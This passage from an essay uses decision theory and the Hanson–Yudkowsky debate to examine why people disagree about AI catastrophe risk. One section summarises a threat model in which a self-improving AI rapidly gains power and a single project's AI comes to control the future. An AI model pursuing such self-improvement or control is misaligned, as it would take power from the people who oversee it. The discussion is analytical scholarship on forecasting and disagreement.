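If a concerned participant and a skeptic hold their groups' final median estimates from the 2023 study, 20 and 0.12 per cent, and meet all the other conditions, their priors must be at least 19.88 percentage points apart, which is far from a common prior. Hellman's bound restricts the ratio between two estimates much less. Priors only one percentage point apart allow one person to say 1 per cent and another to say 0.01 per cent, a hundredfold difference.

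### One rational opinion or many

Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence ever permits more than one rational opinion on a question. The view that it never does is called uniqueness, and those who reject it are called permissivists. One argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes opinions arbitrary. If the evidence permitted estimates of both 1 and 20 per cent, Alice could apparently have chosen between them by tossing a coin.

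Permissivists can answer that everyone needs some standards to get from evidence to a probability, such as how much to favour simple theories or how many past cases establish a pattern. Given Alice's standards, 20 per cent isn't arbitrary, and Bob may have different standards that are just as reasonable. Defenders of uniqueness will then ask what makes both sets of standards reasonable. Someone with a more moderate view could accept that the evidence on AI permits both 1 and 3 per cent but doubt that it permits both 0.12 and 20 per cent.

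*Rational Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Uhlig, 2026) gives an example in which the evidence leaves a definite amount of room for disagreement. Two firms are entering a market. One has an 80 per cent chance of low costs and the other has a 20 per cent chance. Records of many similar pairs show how many firms in each pair had low costs, but not which ones. Neither firm had low costs in 16 per cent of pairs, one did in 68 per cent, and both did in 16 per cent.

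Anyone can recover the two chances from these records by using them as the coefficients of a polynomial and factoring it:

0.16 + 0.68z + 0.16z² = (0.2 + 0.8z)(0.8 + 0.2z)

Each factor contains one firm's chances of high and low costs. The polynomial can be factored into two such pairs of chances in only one way, so the records determine the chances but not which firm has which. Al-Najjar and Uhlig prove a similar result for any number of people and almost any kind of outcome, provided the outcomes are independent. Both owners must therefore agree that one firm is strong and the other weak, but each can believe that their own is the strong one. Owners with these beliefs enter the market more readily than owners who consider both possibilities equally likely, and earn less on average.

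This freedom has limits. The owners would have nothing to disagree about if records showed that all firms had the same chance of low costs, or if records tracked the same two firms by name over many years. But AI is a single case without such records, so two people might agree about how often feared technologies have proved disastrous and disagree only about whether AI will be one of them.

No data of the kind in the example could refute either owner, and Al-Najjar and Uhlig conclude that an outsider has no basis for correcting them. This doesn't show that the owners' confidence is justified. If owners of weak firms are usually just as confident as owners of strong ones, an owner who knows this should question whether their own confidence is evidence that their firm is strong.

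### Hanson's argument about where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this kind of doubt into an argument for common priors. In the usual model, everybody's prior is fixed and common knowledge, so Alice cannot ask how likely she was to end up with a different one. Hanson enlarges the model so that a state specifies both what the world is like and which prior each person has.

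Alice's pre-prior, q, is the probabilities she assigns to these larger states. It represents her beliefs about how people came to have their priors, as they would be if she didn't yet know which prior anybody had. Suppose that her actual prior is P and Bob's is P′. Hanson's consistency condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is

q(E given that Alice has P and Bob has P′) = P(E).

Alice's prior should be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on who has which prior. This condition must hold for every assignment of priors she considers possible, including those that didn't happen. It requires only that her own beliefs be consistent with each other, so Bob may have a completely different pre-prior.

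Now suppose Alice thinks that she and Bob could as easily have had each other's priors, and that E is equally likely either way.

1. By the condition, the probability of E given the actual assignment is P(E).
2. If they had each other's priors, Alice's would be P′. By the same condition, the probability of E given that assignment is P′(E).
3. Alice thinks that E is equally likely under both assignments.
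4. Therefore P(E) = P′(E).

If their priors for E differ, Alice must give up the assumption in step 3. She must believe that she would have had a higher prior for E only in situations where E was more likely. She must also believe that Bob's prior gives her no further information about E once she knows her own, because the right-hand side of the condition doesn't depend on his.

Hanson's main example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To justify this, each would have to believe that their own prior tracks the size of the universe and that the other's does so only insofar as it varies with their own. This is very hard to believe if their priors came from their genes. If there were a gene for optimism, a brother and sister would have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither would be more likely to inherit it in a universe where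 optimism was appropriate. Hanson thinks culture is no better as a justification, because children copy the adults around them and we have little reason to think that some have a special talent for copying the accurate attitudes.

Aaronson argues that differences in friends and schooling don't justify different priors. Alice may say that her prior differs from Bob's because she grew up among different people. But what she learned from them is information, and her prior is what she would have believed without it. The same reply applies to any earlier influence she mentions. In the end, she can say only that she was born as herself and not as Bob, which is hardly evidence about AI.

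### Objections to pre-priors

Alice never had a pre-prior, and there was no moment when she learned which prior she had. Hanson accepts that the pre-prior is counterfactual. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay, describes his condition as a demand that we treat the details of our own creation like an update, and calls his argument interesting but not clearly right. The objection that the pre-prior never existed resembles Gul's complaint about priors, but Bonanno and Nehring's answer to that complaint helps less here, because nobody could have made a bet before having a prior.

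The condition seems reasonable in some cases. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, another online essay, describes an AI designed by a drunk programmer. Its prior includes an optimism setting that runs from −100, which makes it expect constant disaster, to +100, which makes it expect heaven. If the AI learned that its programmer had chosen +100 carelessly, it would have good reason to distrust its optimistic forecasts. But it would then need some idea of what a sensible setting is, and that idea also came from the programmer. People like Alice also have to judge the origins of their priors with the minds those origins gave them.

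The condition may also undermine too much. Alice can imagine having been born with a prior on which the future never resembles the past. If she gave that prior as much credit as her own, she could hardly learn anything. Hanson can reply that this possibility matters only if she thinks that which prior she was born with is unrelated to the truth. Evolution gives her a reason to think it is related, because creatures that couldn't learn from experience would have died out. This reply supports tendencies that almost all people share, but not the ones that make a sister more optimistic than her brother.

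Finally, Alice can satisfy the condition and keep her unusual prior if she believes that its origin was special. Hanson accepts this, and his title refers to the consequence that people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. His argument therefore shows what rational people must believe if they don't share a prior, but it doesn't prove that they do share one. Most people who accept an ordinary scientific account of how temperaments arise will find the required belief difficult to hold. The argument also doesn't determine what the shared prior should be, since Alice and Bob would both satisfy step 4 at 0.12 per cent, at 20 per cent or at any other number.

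### The two starting points in the AI dispute

In the 2023 study, the skeptics started from the slow pace of change, and the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species. It isn't obvious that either starting point is a prior.

Both are statements about history, and both could be true. The concerned participant who lowered their estimate after learning more about early humans based the second partly on evidence. If the starting points rested only on such evidence, both sides could compare what they know about the past and correct each other. But eight weeks of debate did not have that effect.

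The two sides may instead agree about history but disagree about which precedent fits AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice and Bob both put the risk at 0.1 per cent if AI is like earlier technologies and at 40 per cent if it is like the arrival of a more intelligent species. If Alice thinks the two comparisons are equally likely to be right, she will put the overall risk at about 20 per cent. Bob will put it at 0.12 per cent only if he gives the species comparison a probability of 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Their disagreement resembles that of the two firms' owners, who agree about the records but not about which firm is which.

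Evidence can still affect the choice of comparison, such as evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals of their own and whether they would still need people to keep them running. But Alice and Bob may agree on all such facts and still disagree about how similar two things must be before one is a good guide to the other. That disagreement looks much more like a difference in priors, or in what permissivists call standards.

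Alice and Bob can find out how much of their disagreement comes from different priors by considering the same imaginary history. For example, they could suppose that three of the last ten major technologies had each killed a tenth of the world's population, and say what they would then expect from AI. If they would give the same answer for every history they can think of, their priors are probably close, and they should look for something one of them has got wrong about the real past. If they still disagree widely whatever history they imagine, their priors probably differ.

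### What each side would have to believe about itself

Suppose the whole gap between 20 and 0.12 per cent comes from priors, and Alice and Bob have already taken all their shared evidence into account. Hanson's condition still applies, because he shows that it holds given any background information. We can then work out how closely each person's outlook would have to track the truth.

An estimate of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 per cent means odds of about 1 to 832. Alice must therefore believe that the odds of a catastrophe are 208 times as high if she has her actual outlook as they would be if she had Bob's. A medical test this informative would correctly identify about 93.5 per cent of sick people and the same share of healthy people. Bob must believe that his own outlook is equally informative, and each must think that the other's outlook adds no information.

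If Bob thinks he was equally likely to end up with either outlook, the condition commits him to the following:

| | Chance that he would have been worried | Chance that he would have been skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| If a catastrophe is coming | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| If it is not | 44.5% | 55.5% |

So Bob can remain at 0.12 per cent only if he is almost certain that he would have been worried if a catastrophe were coming. By the same table, Alice must accept that she had a 44.5 per cent chance of being worried even if no catastrophe is coming.

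It is hard to find an origin for either outlook that would justify it this well. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, and they could say that expecting slow change has worked for them on hundreds of questions. This is evidence that they are good at forecasting. But those questions were short-run, and expecting slow change would probably have worked on most of them whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe decades later.

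Many in the concerned group came through communities where worry about AI is common. They could say that studying the subject made them worried. If so, they have evidence to share, and it should also affect skeptics who study it, but the skeptics read a lot during the project and hardly changed their views. People who find long theoretical arguments convincing are also more likely to join such communities, and this would be true even if the arguments were wrong.

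Neither origin comes close to justifying a factor of 208, so anyone who accepts Hanson's condition should doubt that different priors can justify the whole gap. A permissivist can reject the condition and keep their estimate. But if they defend the estimate only by saying that different standards are reasonable, they can't also call the other side irrational just for having different standards.

Alice and Bob can each ask the other what would have led them to the opposite view, and whether that would have been more likely to happen if the opposite view were correct. If Bob says "different friends", he should trust his outlook less, unless his choice of friends depended on how dangerous AI is. If he mentions something he has read or observed, they have found evidence to discuss. If he says he would have reached the same view anyway because he reasons better than Alice, he is relying on a self-favouring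 prior unless he has evidence for that claim.

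## Whether disputants meet the standards they apply to others

A self-favouring prior is a starting belief, held without evidence, that one reasons better than others. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson argue that such priors cause most human disagreement, and that people condemn them in others while holding them themselves. They ask whether disagreements are honest because this is easier to answer than whether they are rational. We only need to know which differences in priors people accept in others, and don't have to settle which differences are acceptable.

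The economists Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it comes mainly from people breaking rules of reasoning that they profess and hold others to, which someone can do while sincerely believing every word they say. Cowen and Hanson rejected the simpler explanation that people lie about their opinions, because most people feel that they believe what they say in an argument.

### The argument

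1. Truth-seeking people with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree, even if they fall somewhat short of Aumann's other assumptions.
2. People knowingly disagree all the time, so they must have different priors or want something other than the truth.
3. Nobody starts life with a separate opinion on every topic they will later argue about, because there are more such topics than there are bits of information in human DNA. But people could start life with one general belief, that they reason better than others, and this could produce disagreement on any topic.
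4. People criticise others for believing flattering things about themselves without good reason.
5. Most disagreement therefore comes from breaking a standard that people apply to others.

Suppose Alice happens to read a frightening article about AI first, and Bob a reassuring one. Their first impressions of the risk are 60 and 20 per cent. If they gave both impressions equal weight, they would agree on 40 per cent. But if the general belief in step 3 leads each to give their own impression three quarters of the weight, Alice ends at 50 per cent and Bob at 30, and hearing the same numbers again won't change that. On the next topic, chance will give them new first impressions, and they will disagree about that too.

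The weights that Alice and Bob claim for themselves add up to 150 per cent, but in this simple model the correct weights add up to 100. If Alice's impression should get three quarters of the weight, Bob's should get one quarter, and Alice and Bob should both end at 50 per cent. One person's better judgement therefore can't explain the disagreement unless they also disagree about whose judgement is better.

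If Alice listed everything that bears on whether she or Bob is more reliable, such as their education, experience and past mistakes, she would learn nothing more about who is right from the fact that she is Alice. Cowen and Hanson call this principle indexical independence, after "indexical" words such as "I", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking. A self-favouring prior violates the principle because Alice believes that Alice reasons better, but would have believed that Bob does if she had been Bob.

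As evidence for step 4, the paper mentions complaints about judges who hear cases in which they have an interest, and about managers who trust their own judgement over that of better-qualified engineers. As evidence that people hold flattering beliefs anyway, it cites a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. The second result is stronger evidence, because only ten sociologists can be in the top ten, whereas most professors could be better than average if a few were dreadful.

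### Self-deception, and what to do about it

People are usually embarrassed when shown that they have contradicted themselves, but they seldom mind disagreeing with others. Cowen and Hanson give two reasons. First, self-confidence is useful even when it is inaccurate. A salesman who believes in his product sells more of it, and a scientist who overrates a project works harder on it. Second, people can easily hide a self-favouring prior from themselves, because they can always blame the other person for the disagreement. If Alice asks Bob why he thinks so highly of his own judgement, he will mention a project that went well.

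Cowen and Hanson treat the usefulness of confidence as the deeper reason people disagree, because academics who accept the theory of disagreement still disagree, even with one another. Many of these academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity.

Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people could be "meta-rational", meaning honest truth-seekers who act as if they understand the theory and who follow the standards most people uphold. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C long conversations with random others, about f²CN/2 pairs should stop having dishonest disagreements. If one in 10,000 of two million academics were meta-rational, and each academic had a thousand of these conversations, there should be ten such pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, and conclude that meta-rational people must be very rare or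 unable to recognise each other. But ten pairs would be easy to miss among so many academics, since nobody has a reason to notice people who agree.

Someone who wants to do better should ask how sure they can be that, on this topic and now, they are seeking the truth more than the other person is. Intelligence and knowledge matter mainly as clues to which of the two is deceiving themselves. Nobody can agree with everyone, because other people disagree with each other, including about where the middle lies. Cowen and Hanson therefore suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion, informal analysis and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. One might then disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly than oneself. They admit that self-deceivers could pick whichever signs favour their own side, and they offer no general recipe. Another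 honest option is to keep one's self-favouring prior and stop criticising other people for theirs.

### Objections

Some people do reason better than others, and the argument allows them to favour their own judgement if they have evidence of this. A superforecaster, for example, can point to a record on hundreds of questions. If Alice has such a record, and Bob has seen it and has nothing comparable, both should give her judgement more weight. If Bob refuses, they will go on disagreeing even though Alice has broken no standard. One self-favouring person is enough to keep a disagreement going, so even if most disagreements are dishonest, most of the people in them may be honest.

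People who defer to others may also drop unusual but good ideas before anyone finds out whether they are right. But people can work on an idea without believing it. Alice could sensibly spend years on a theory that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being true, if a great deal depends on it. This may be hard in practice, because many people need confidence to keep going. Deference also hides information if everyone reports only the estimate they reach after hearing everyone else's. Alice can avoid that by giving separate numbers for her own impression and for her estimate after taking other people's views into account.

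The argument also starts from informal observations about disagreement, and none of the surveys Cowen and Hanson cite measures how much disagreement self-favouring priors cause. Andreoni and Mylovanov's urn experiment is better evidence, because the students in it favoured their own bets for no good reason. However, a minority of the students produced most of the bias, which suggests that strong self-favouring may be a habit of some people rather than of nearly everyone.

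Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. People who laugh at the sociologists may object only that the belief contradicts the evidence, since most of the sociologists must be wrong. That standard is milder than one that forbids people to favour themselves when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Someone who applies only the milder standard to others can have a self-favouring prior without being dishonest in the paper's sense.

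### Two people who knew the theorem

If ignorance of the theorem were the main cause of disagreement, people who understood it should disagree less. Hanson had published several extensions of it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on drafts of Cowen and Hanson's paper. Yet in late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI for weeks on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

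They agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's mental work. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to keep improving its own design could gain power suddenly, perhaps within weeks, though he wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years. A single project could then get so far ahead that its AI would control the future, which would be a disaster unless the builders had solved the hard problem of giving the AI good values.

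Hanson expected rapid change too, with the economy perhaps doubling in a week to a month, but he thought many firms and countries would share in it. He gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar layout, yet chimpanzees do no science, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference. He saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and psychologists have documented many ways people fail at simple reasoning. An AI that corrected such flaws in itself would also become better at finding the next improvement.

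Hanson answered with the story of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make tools that would help them develop still better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it never came close to dominating anything. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that a large community of builders and users usually supplies them. He thought minds were similar, depending more on "content", meaning accumulated knowledge and routines, than on "architecture". He thought that even twenty great insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness and together improving it about a millionfold, would be nowhere near enough for it to take over the world.

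He also read the chimpanzee evidence differently. He thought humans pulled ahead because they became able to pass on what they had learned, and that it was unclear how many more changes of that size were left to find. Yudkowsky replied that people had raised chimpanzees in human surroundings, and that even the most famous of them had not become a scientist.

Hanson and Yudkowsky thus disagreed mainly about how many powerful insights about minds remain and how much each would contribute. Neither had data on this. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights, and he called the guess intuitive. Hanson relied on how innovation has usually worked, which is good evidence only if AI resembles earlier technologies in this respect.

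### How each explained the failure to agree

In the 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky told the audience that he and Hanson should have agreed by now, since both knew Aumann's theorem, and that it was "really quite embarrassing" that they hadn't. By Hanson's count, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson didn't take much credit for the shift, because he thinks the contrarian usually wins such debates.

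In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part of resolving a disagreement is finding out why one believes what one does, and that each person has to do this for themselves. He described a walk on which he asked himself, until he was mentally exhausted, what he really knew about how far the problem of AI comes down to a few large insights. But he also theorized that Hanson, as an economist, treated AIs as sealed boxes that behave like people but cost less, and so missed what would happen when somebody opened the box and redesigned the mind inside.

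Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning relied on abstractions that nobody had tested against experience. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the real objection. He pointed out that Hanson's own model of economic growth with intelligent machines was equally new, and that most economists would reject its conclusions too. Hanson replied that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of growth, and that he had also given detailed reasons for doubting Yudkowsky's reasoning.

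Hanson asked what Yudkowsky knew that nearly all AI researchers and economists did not, and why he couldn't tell them. He said the scenario was flattering to would-be Einsteins because it made people with deep insights more important than they had ever been. In a later post he contrasted his own "dry account" of competition with Yudkowsky's "grand inspiring saga", in which a few geniuses create a god. Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly".

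Each man therefore blamed the impasse largely on a fault in the other's thinking, as Cowen and Hanson's theory would lead us to expect. But ordinary misunderstanding was also part of the cause. For example, Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting that an AI would become more than twenty orders of magnitude more capable in about a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected some years of growth before the critical point and another two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. The online essay *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* cites the debate as one that was never really resolved, and suggests that even people who make a serious effort to understand each other may need years to resolve a disagreement.

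Yudkowsky also described more generally how two people who know the theorem can fail to agree. Suppose Alice says a fair coin has an 80 per cent chance of having landed heads, and Bob, who has separate evidence, replies with 25 per cent.

- If Bob accepts Alice's evidence in full, it favours heads by 4 to 1. His answer corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, so his own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1. Alice should move to 25 per cent.
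- If Bob thinks Alice is overconfident and counts her evidence as only 2 to 1, his own evidence must favour tails by 6 to 1. If Alice is sure that her evidence deserves 4 to 1, she should combine the two and move to 40 per cent. (The book says 57 per cent, which doesn't follow from its other figures.)

Alice and Bob now disagree about how far to trust Alice. She knows her own reasoning better than Bob does, but she also has more reason to overrate it. Yudkowsky wrote that arguments about this tend to end in "psychoanalysis and noise".

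He listed three reasons people give for persisting at that point: the other person is clearly wrong in their arguments, has clearly not taken opposing arguments into account, or clearly trusts themselves too much. He warned that creationists could give all three, and that a fault which isn't obvious to onlookers may not be there. Hanson added that if Alice knows Bob would persist only when she clearly has one of these faults, then his persistence is evidence that she has one, and she should back down. She can justifiably persist only if she thinks Bob is less careful than that.

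### The debate about modesty

The two men had already argued about this in general terms. According to the LessWrong forum's entry on the *modesty argument*, rational people who have common knowledge of a disagreement about a simple fact should each move towards the other's estimate until they agree. Yudkowsky rejected this as a general rule in 2006. He argued that perfect reasoners agree because each follows the evidence, so people who simply aim for agreement copy the result without the reasoning that makes it worth having. He also thought one side is sometimes plainly right. One of his examples was a customer who couldn't get the phone company Verizon to see that 0.002 cents is different from 0.002 dollars.

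Hanson replied that we can recognise a mistake without knowing exactly how to fix it. If someone gives an event a 30 per cent chance of happening and a 90 per cent chance of not happening, we know something is wrong. Scaling the numbers down to 25 and 75 is a reasonable repair, even if it isn't always the best one, and he recommended moving to a middle position as a similar repair for disagreements. He accepted that one side is sometimes obviously right, but asked how people can tell when this is so, since feeling certain is a very unreliable sign. We hear about the Verizon customer because he was right, and most customers who argue with the company about their bills are probably wrong. One reader answered that this customer could have had independent evidence of his ability, such as good mathematics test results.

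Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017, objecting to the idea that people should judge their own reliability only by the average reliability of everyone who thinks they reason well. He argued that, by this rule, you should now believe there is about a one in three chance that you are asleep, because dreamers also tend to think they are awake. He thought people should use everything they know about themselves, including any methods they have learned for avoiding common errors.

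This is a good objection to the crude rule, but Cowen and Hanson don't defend that rule. They advise looking for signs of who is more likely to be deceiving themselves, which is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky wants people to use. He still has to show that the evidence is good enough. Studying how people go wrong is weak evidence that someone goes wrong less often, unless their results have improved too. A reader of the 2017 essay suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament, where he could show such an improvement.

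Yudkowsky also described a case in which he did learn to defer. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they have spent and can't get back. His colleague Anna Salamon heard his reasons and still thought they should improvise a lesson and see what happened. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. He revised his view of their relative judgement because of a result they could both see, and he and Hanson had no such result to learn from in 2008.

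### Questions to ask of oneself

Cowen and Hanson's argument suggests several questions that anyone in a dispute can ask themselves. For Hanson and Yudkowsky, the answer to each is less one-sided than either man's account of the other.

One test of an argument is whether the person making it would accept it if someone used it against them. Hanson asked what Yudkowsky knew that most experts did not. Five days later, Hanson recommended that people pay to have their bodies frozen when they die, in the hope that future technology could revive them. He called this view "quite contrarian" and noted that doctors won't call the procedure medicine. He gave reasons for his view, but Yudkowsky had also given reasons for his. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't necessarily trust experts on economic growth, because all their experience was of humans, but neither he nor anyone else had experience of minds smarter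 than humans.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each had a personal reason to prefer his own view. If AI could improve itself as suddenly as Yudkowsky thought, his institute was doing some of the most important work in the world. If Hanson was right, economics was the proper tool for studying the future of AI, and he had already published an economic model of it. Yudkowsky probably had more at stake, because he had built his career around the prospect of sudden self-improvement.

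In their 2008 posts on the impasse, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky reported shifting his view because of the other's opinion, as well as his arguments. Both gave way on smaller points. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to a list of factors that might let one competitor dominate. In 2011 he also described a scenario closer to Yudkowsky's fears, though he thought it relatively unlikely. If people learned to copy human brains into software when computing was already cheap, the first group to succeed could make a great many copies very quickly. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI had advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than the picture he had defended against Hanson implied.

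Their overall disagreement was harder to track, because they mostly expressed their confidence in words. In the live debate, Hanson spoke of a "small chance" and Yudkowsky of a "very strong reason" to expect a local explosion. If each had given a probability after every round, readers could have seen whether either was learning anything from the other. Yudkowsky has remained concerned. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a later conversation in which he calls for an international treaty banning anyone from building superintelligence. The other speaker, Mark Miller, shares Yudkowsky's long-term goals but thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single AI ends up in control.

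Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson showed that he reasoned better using evidence the other would accept. Yudkowsky offered tests for his own predictions, such as whether he felt worried that he would later have to explain why he had been wrong. That can show how confident he is, but Hanson could have felt just as confident. Hanson could point to the experience of his profession, but the two were arguing about whether that experience applied to AI.

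These answers show that each man relied on his own judgement at points where the other had no reason to trust it, but they don't prove that either was dishonest in Cowen and Hanson's sense. Their dispute is also only one case, and it is famous because they failed to agree.

At one point Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to a better method. Hanson proposed asking his colleague Garrett Jones, an economist who studies intelligence and growth, to assess their models. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had already discussed the issue with Hanson. He explained that he didn't cite a scientist who shared one of his own views because they had discussed it too much for the scientist to be an unbiased referee. Hanson said that Jones had seen and liked his growth paper but had not discussed Yudkowsky's ideas with him, and Yudkowsky agreed to read Jones's reply. Two people who want to test themselves could also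 write down, before they hear from the referee, how much they will change their views if the verdict goes against them.

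## Whether new shared evidence closes the gap

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had no results that both could learn from, whereas people who argue about AI risk now have several years of them. When discussion fails to resolve a disagreement because two people have different priors, new evidence may still narrow it, but the evidence has to be strong and both people have to interpret it in much the same way.

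### What evidence does to unequal priors

Updating is easiest to calculate using odds. If a finding is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, anyone who accepts that figure should multiply their odds of a catastrophe by ten. Suppose Alice and Bob start from the final medians of the 2023 study, 20 and 0.12 per cent. Alice's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71 per cent. Bob's go from 1:832 to 10:832, or about 1.2 per cent. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though both updated correctly on the same finding. Alice's odds remain 208 times Bob's because both multiplied by ten.

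| Strength of the evidence | Alice | Bob | Gap in points | Ratio of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times likelier if no catastrophe is coming | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 | 203 |
| No evidence | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| 10 times likelier if one is coming | 71% | 1.2% | 70 | 60 |
| 58 times likelier | 93.5% | 6.5% | 87 | 14 |
| 1,000 times likelier | 99.6% | 55% | 45 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 times likelier | 99.96% | 92% | 8 | 1.1 |

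Alarming evidence widens the gap between the two estimates, in percentage points, until the evidence is about 58 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Stronger evidence than that narrows it. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap in points from the start but barely changes the ratio between the estimates. A widening gap therefore doesn't mean that someone is ignoring the facts. Ten independent findings, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, combine to a factor of about 1,000, so the evidence needn't come from one dramatic event.

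Before the evidence arrives, Alice and Bob will each expect it to move the other's estimate towards their own. Suppose a test gives an alarming result half the time if a catastrophe is coming and 5 per cent of the time if not. Alice expects Bob's estimate to rise, on average, from 0.12 to 0.22 per cent. Bob expects Alice's to fall, on average, from 20 to about 15 per cent, because he thinks the result will probably be reassuring.

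Alice and Bob can find out what kind of disagreement they have by each writing down how many times more likely some future result would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. If they write the same number, they interpret the evidence the same way and can calculate how much more of it they would need to bring their estimates close together. If their numbers differ, they disagree about what the result would mean, and even a lot of evidence may not help.

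### When opinions merge, and when they don't

The usual reason for optimism is that priors should matter less as data accumulate. Savage held that people who give the truth any chance will eventually learn it from informative evidence. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree about which events have zero probability, their predictions about future evidence will eventually converge.

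People can agree about what evidence they will see and still disagree about what it shows. Alice and Bob might both predict that AI systems will pass 95 per cent of their safety tests but disagree about whether a system that passes is safe. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proved that even a tiny doubt about how evidence relates to the truth can leave two people's beliefs far apart for ever. One of its examples is a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments, so more of the same evidence can eventually count for less.

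Their main example uses only two possible states and two kinds of signal. The version here changes the figures to suit AI risk. Suppose that AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, and that Alice and Bob watch a long series of tests. Alice expects about 70 per cent of the results to be alarming if a catastrophe is coming and about 30 per cent if not. Bob expects about 72 and 28 per cent. Each allows for an error of half a percentage point in either direction. Each also sees a 1 per cent chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any share of alarming results is equally likely. The share turns out to be 70 per cent.

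| Tests so far | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 500 | 99.8% | almost 60% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| No limit | 99.96% | 0.12% |

After 500 tests, Bob can't tell 70 per cent from the 72 per cent he expected, so he treats the results as strong evidence of danger. After 10,000 tests, luck can no longer explain the difference, so he decides that the tests were uninformative and goes back to his prior. Before the first test, each of them would have been about 99 per cent sure of learning the truth, and equally sure that the other would learn nothing.

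The example depends on Alice and Bob having very precise expectations and dropping them abruptly. Acemoglu and colleagues show that disagreement can last if people think large surprises are merely unlikely, but not if the chance of a surprise falls with its size as steeply as in a bell curve. They also prove that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs stay close for a long middle period, even if they later diverge.

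Nobody will have 10,000 comparable tests of whether AI causes a catastrophe, so what happens in the long run matters less here than doubt about what the evidence means. There is plenty of that doubt. In the 2023 study, the same METR finding would have made one concerned participant less worried and one skeptic more worried.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks, or standard tests, and the fourth is the annual mathematics contest for the world's best school students.

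| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results all depend on how quickly language models improved, so they favour the experts' view of AI progress by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 they would if they were independent.

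Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts seem to have expected faster change in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

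Alice and Bob might have used such a record to decide whose judgement to trust about the long run. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the settled questions and estimates of long-term risk. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because only a few of the questions concerned it, but neither side can use it to claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

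### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025 the institute began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a new group that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. In the first survey, the panel forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

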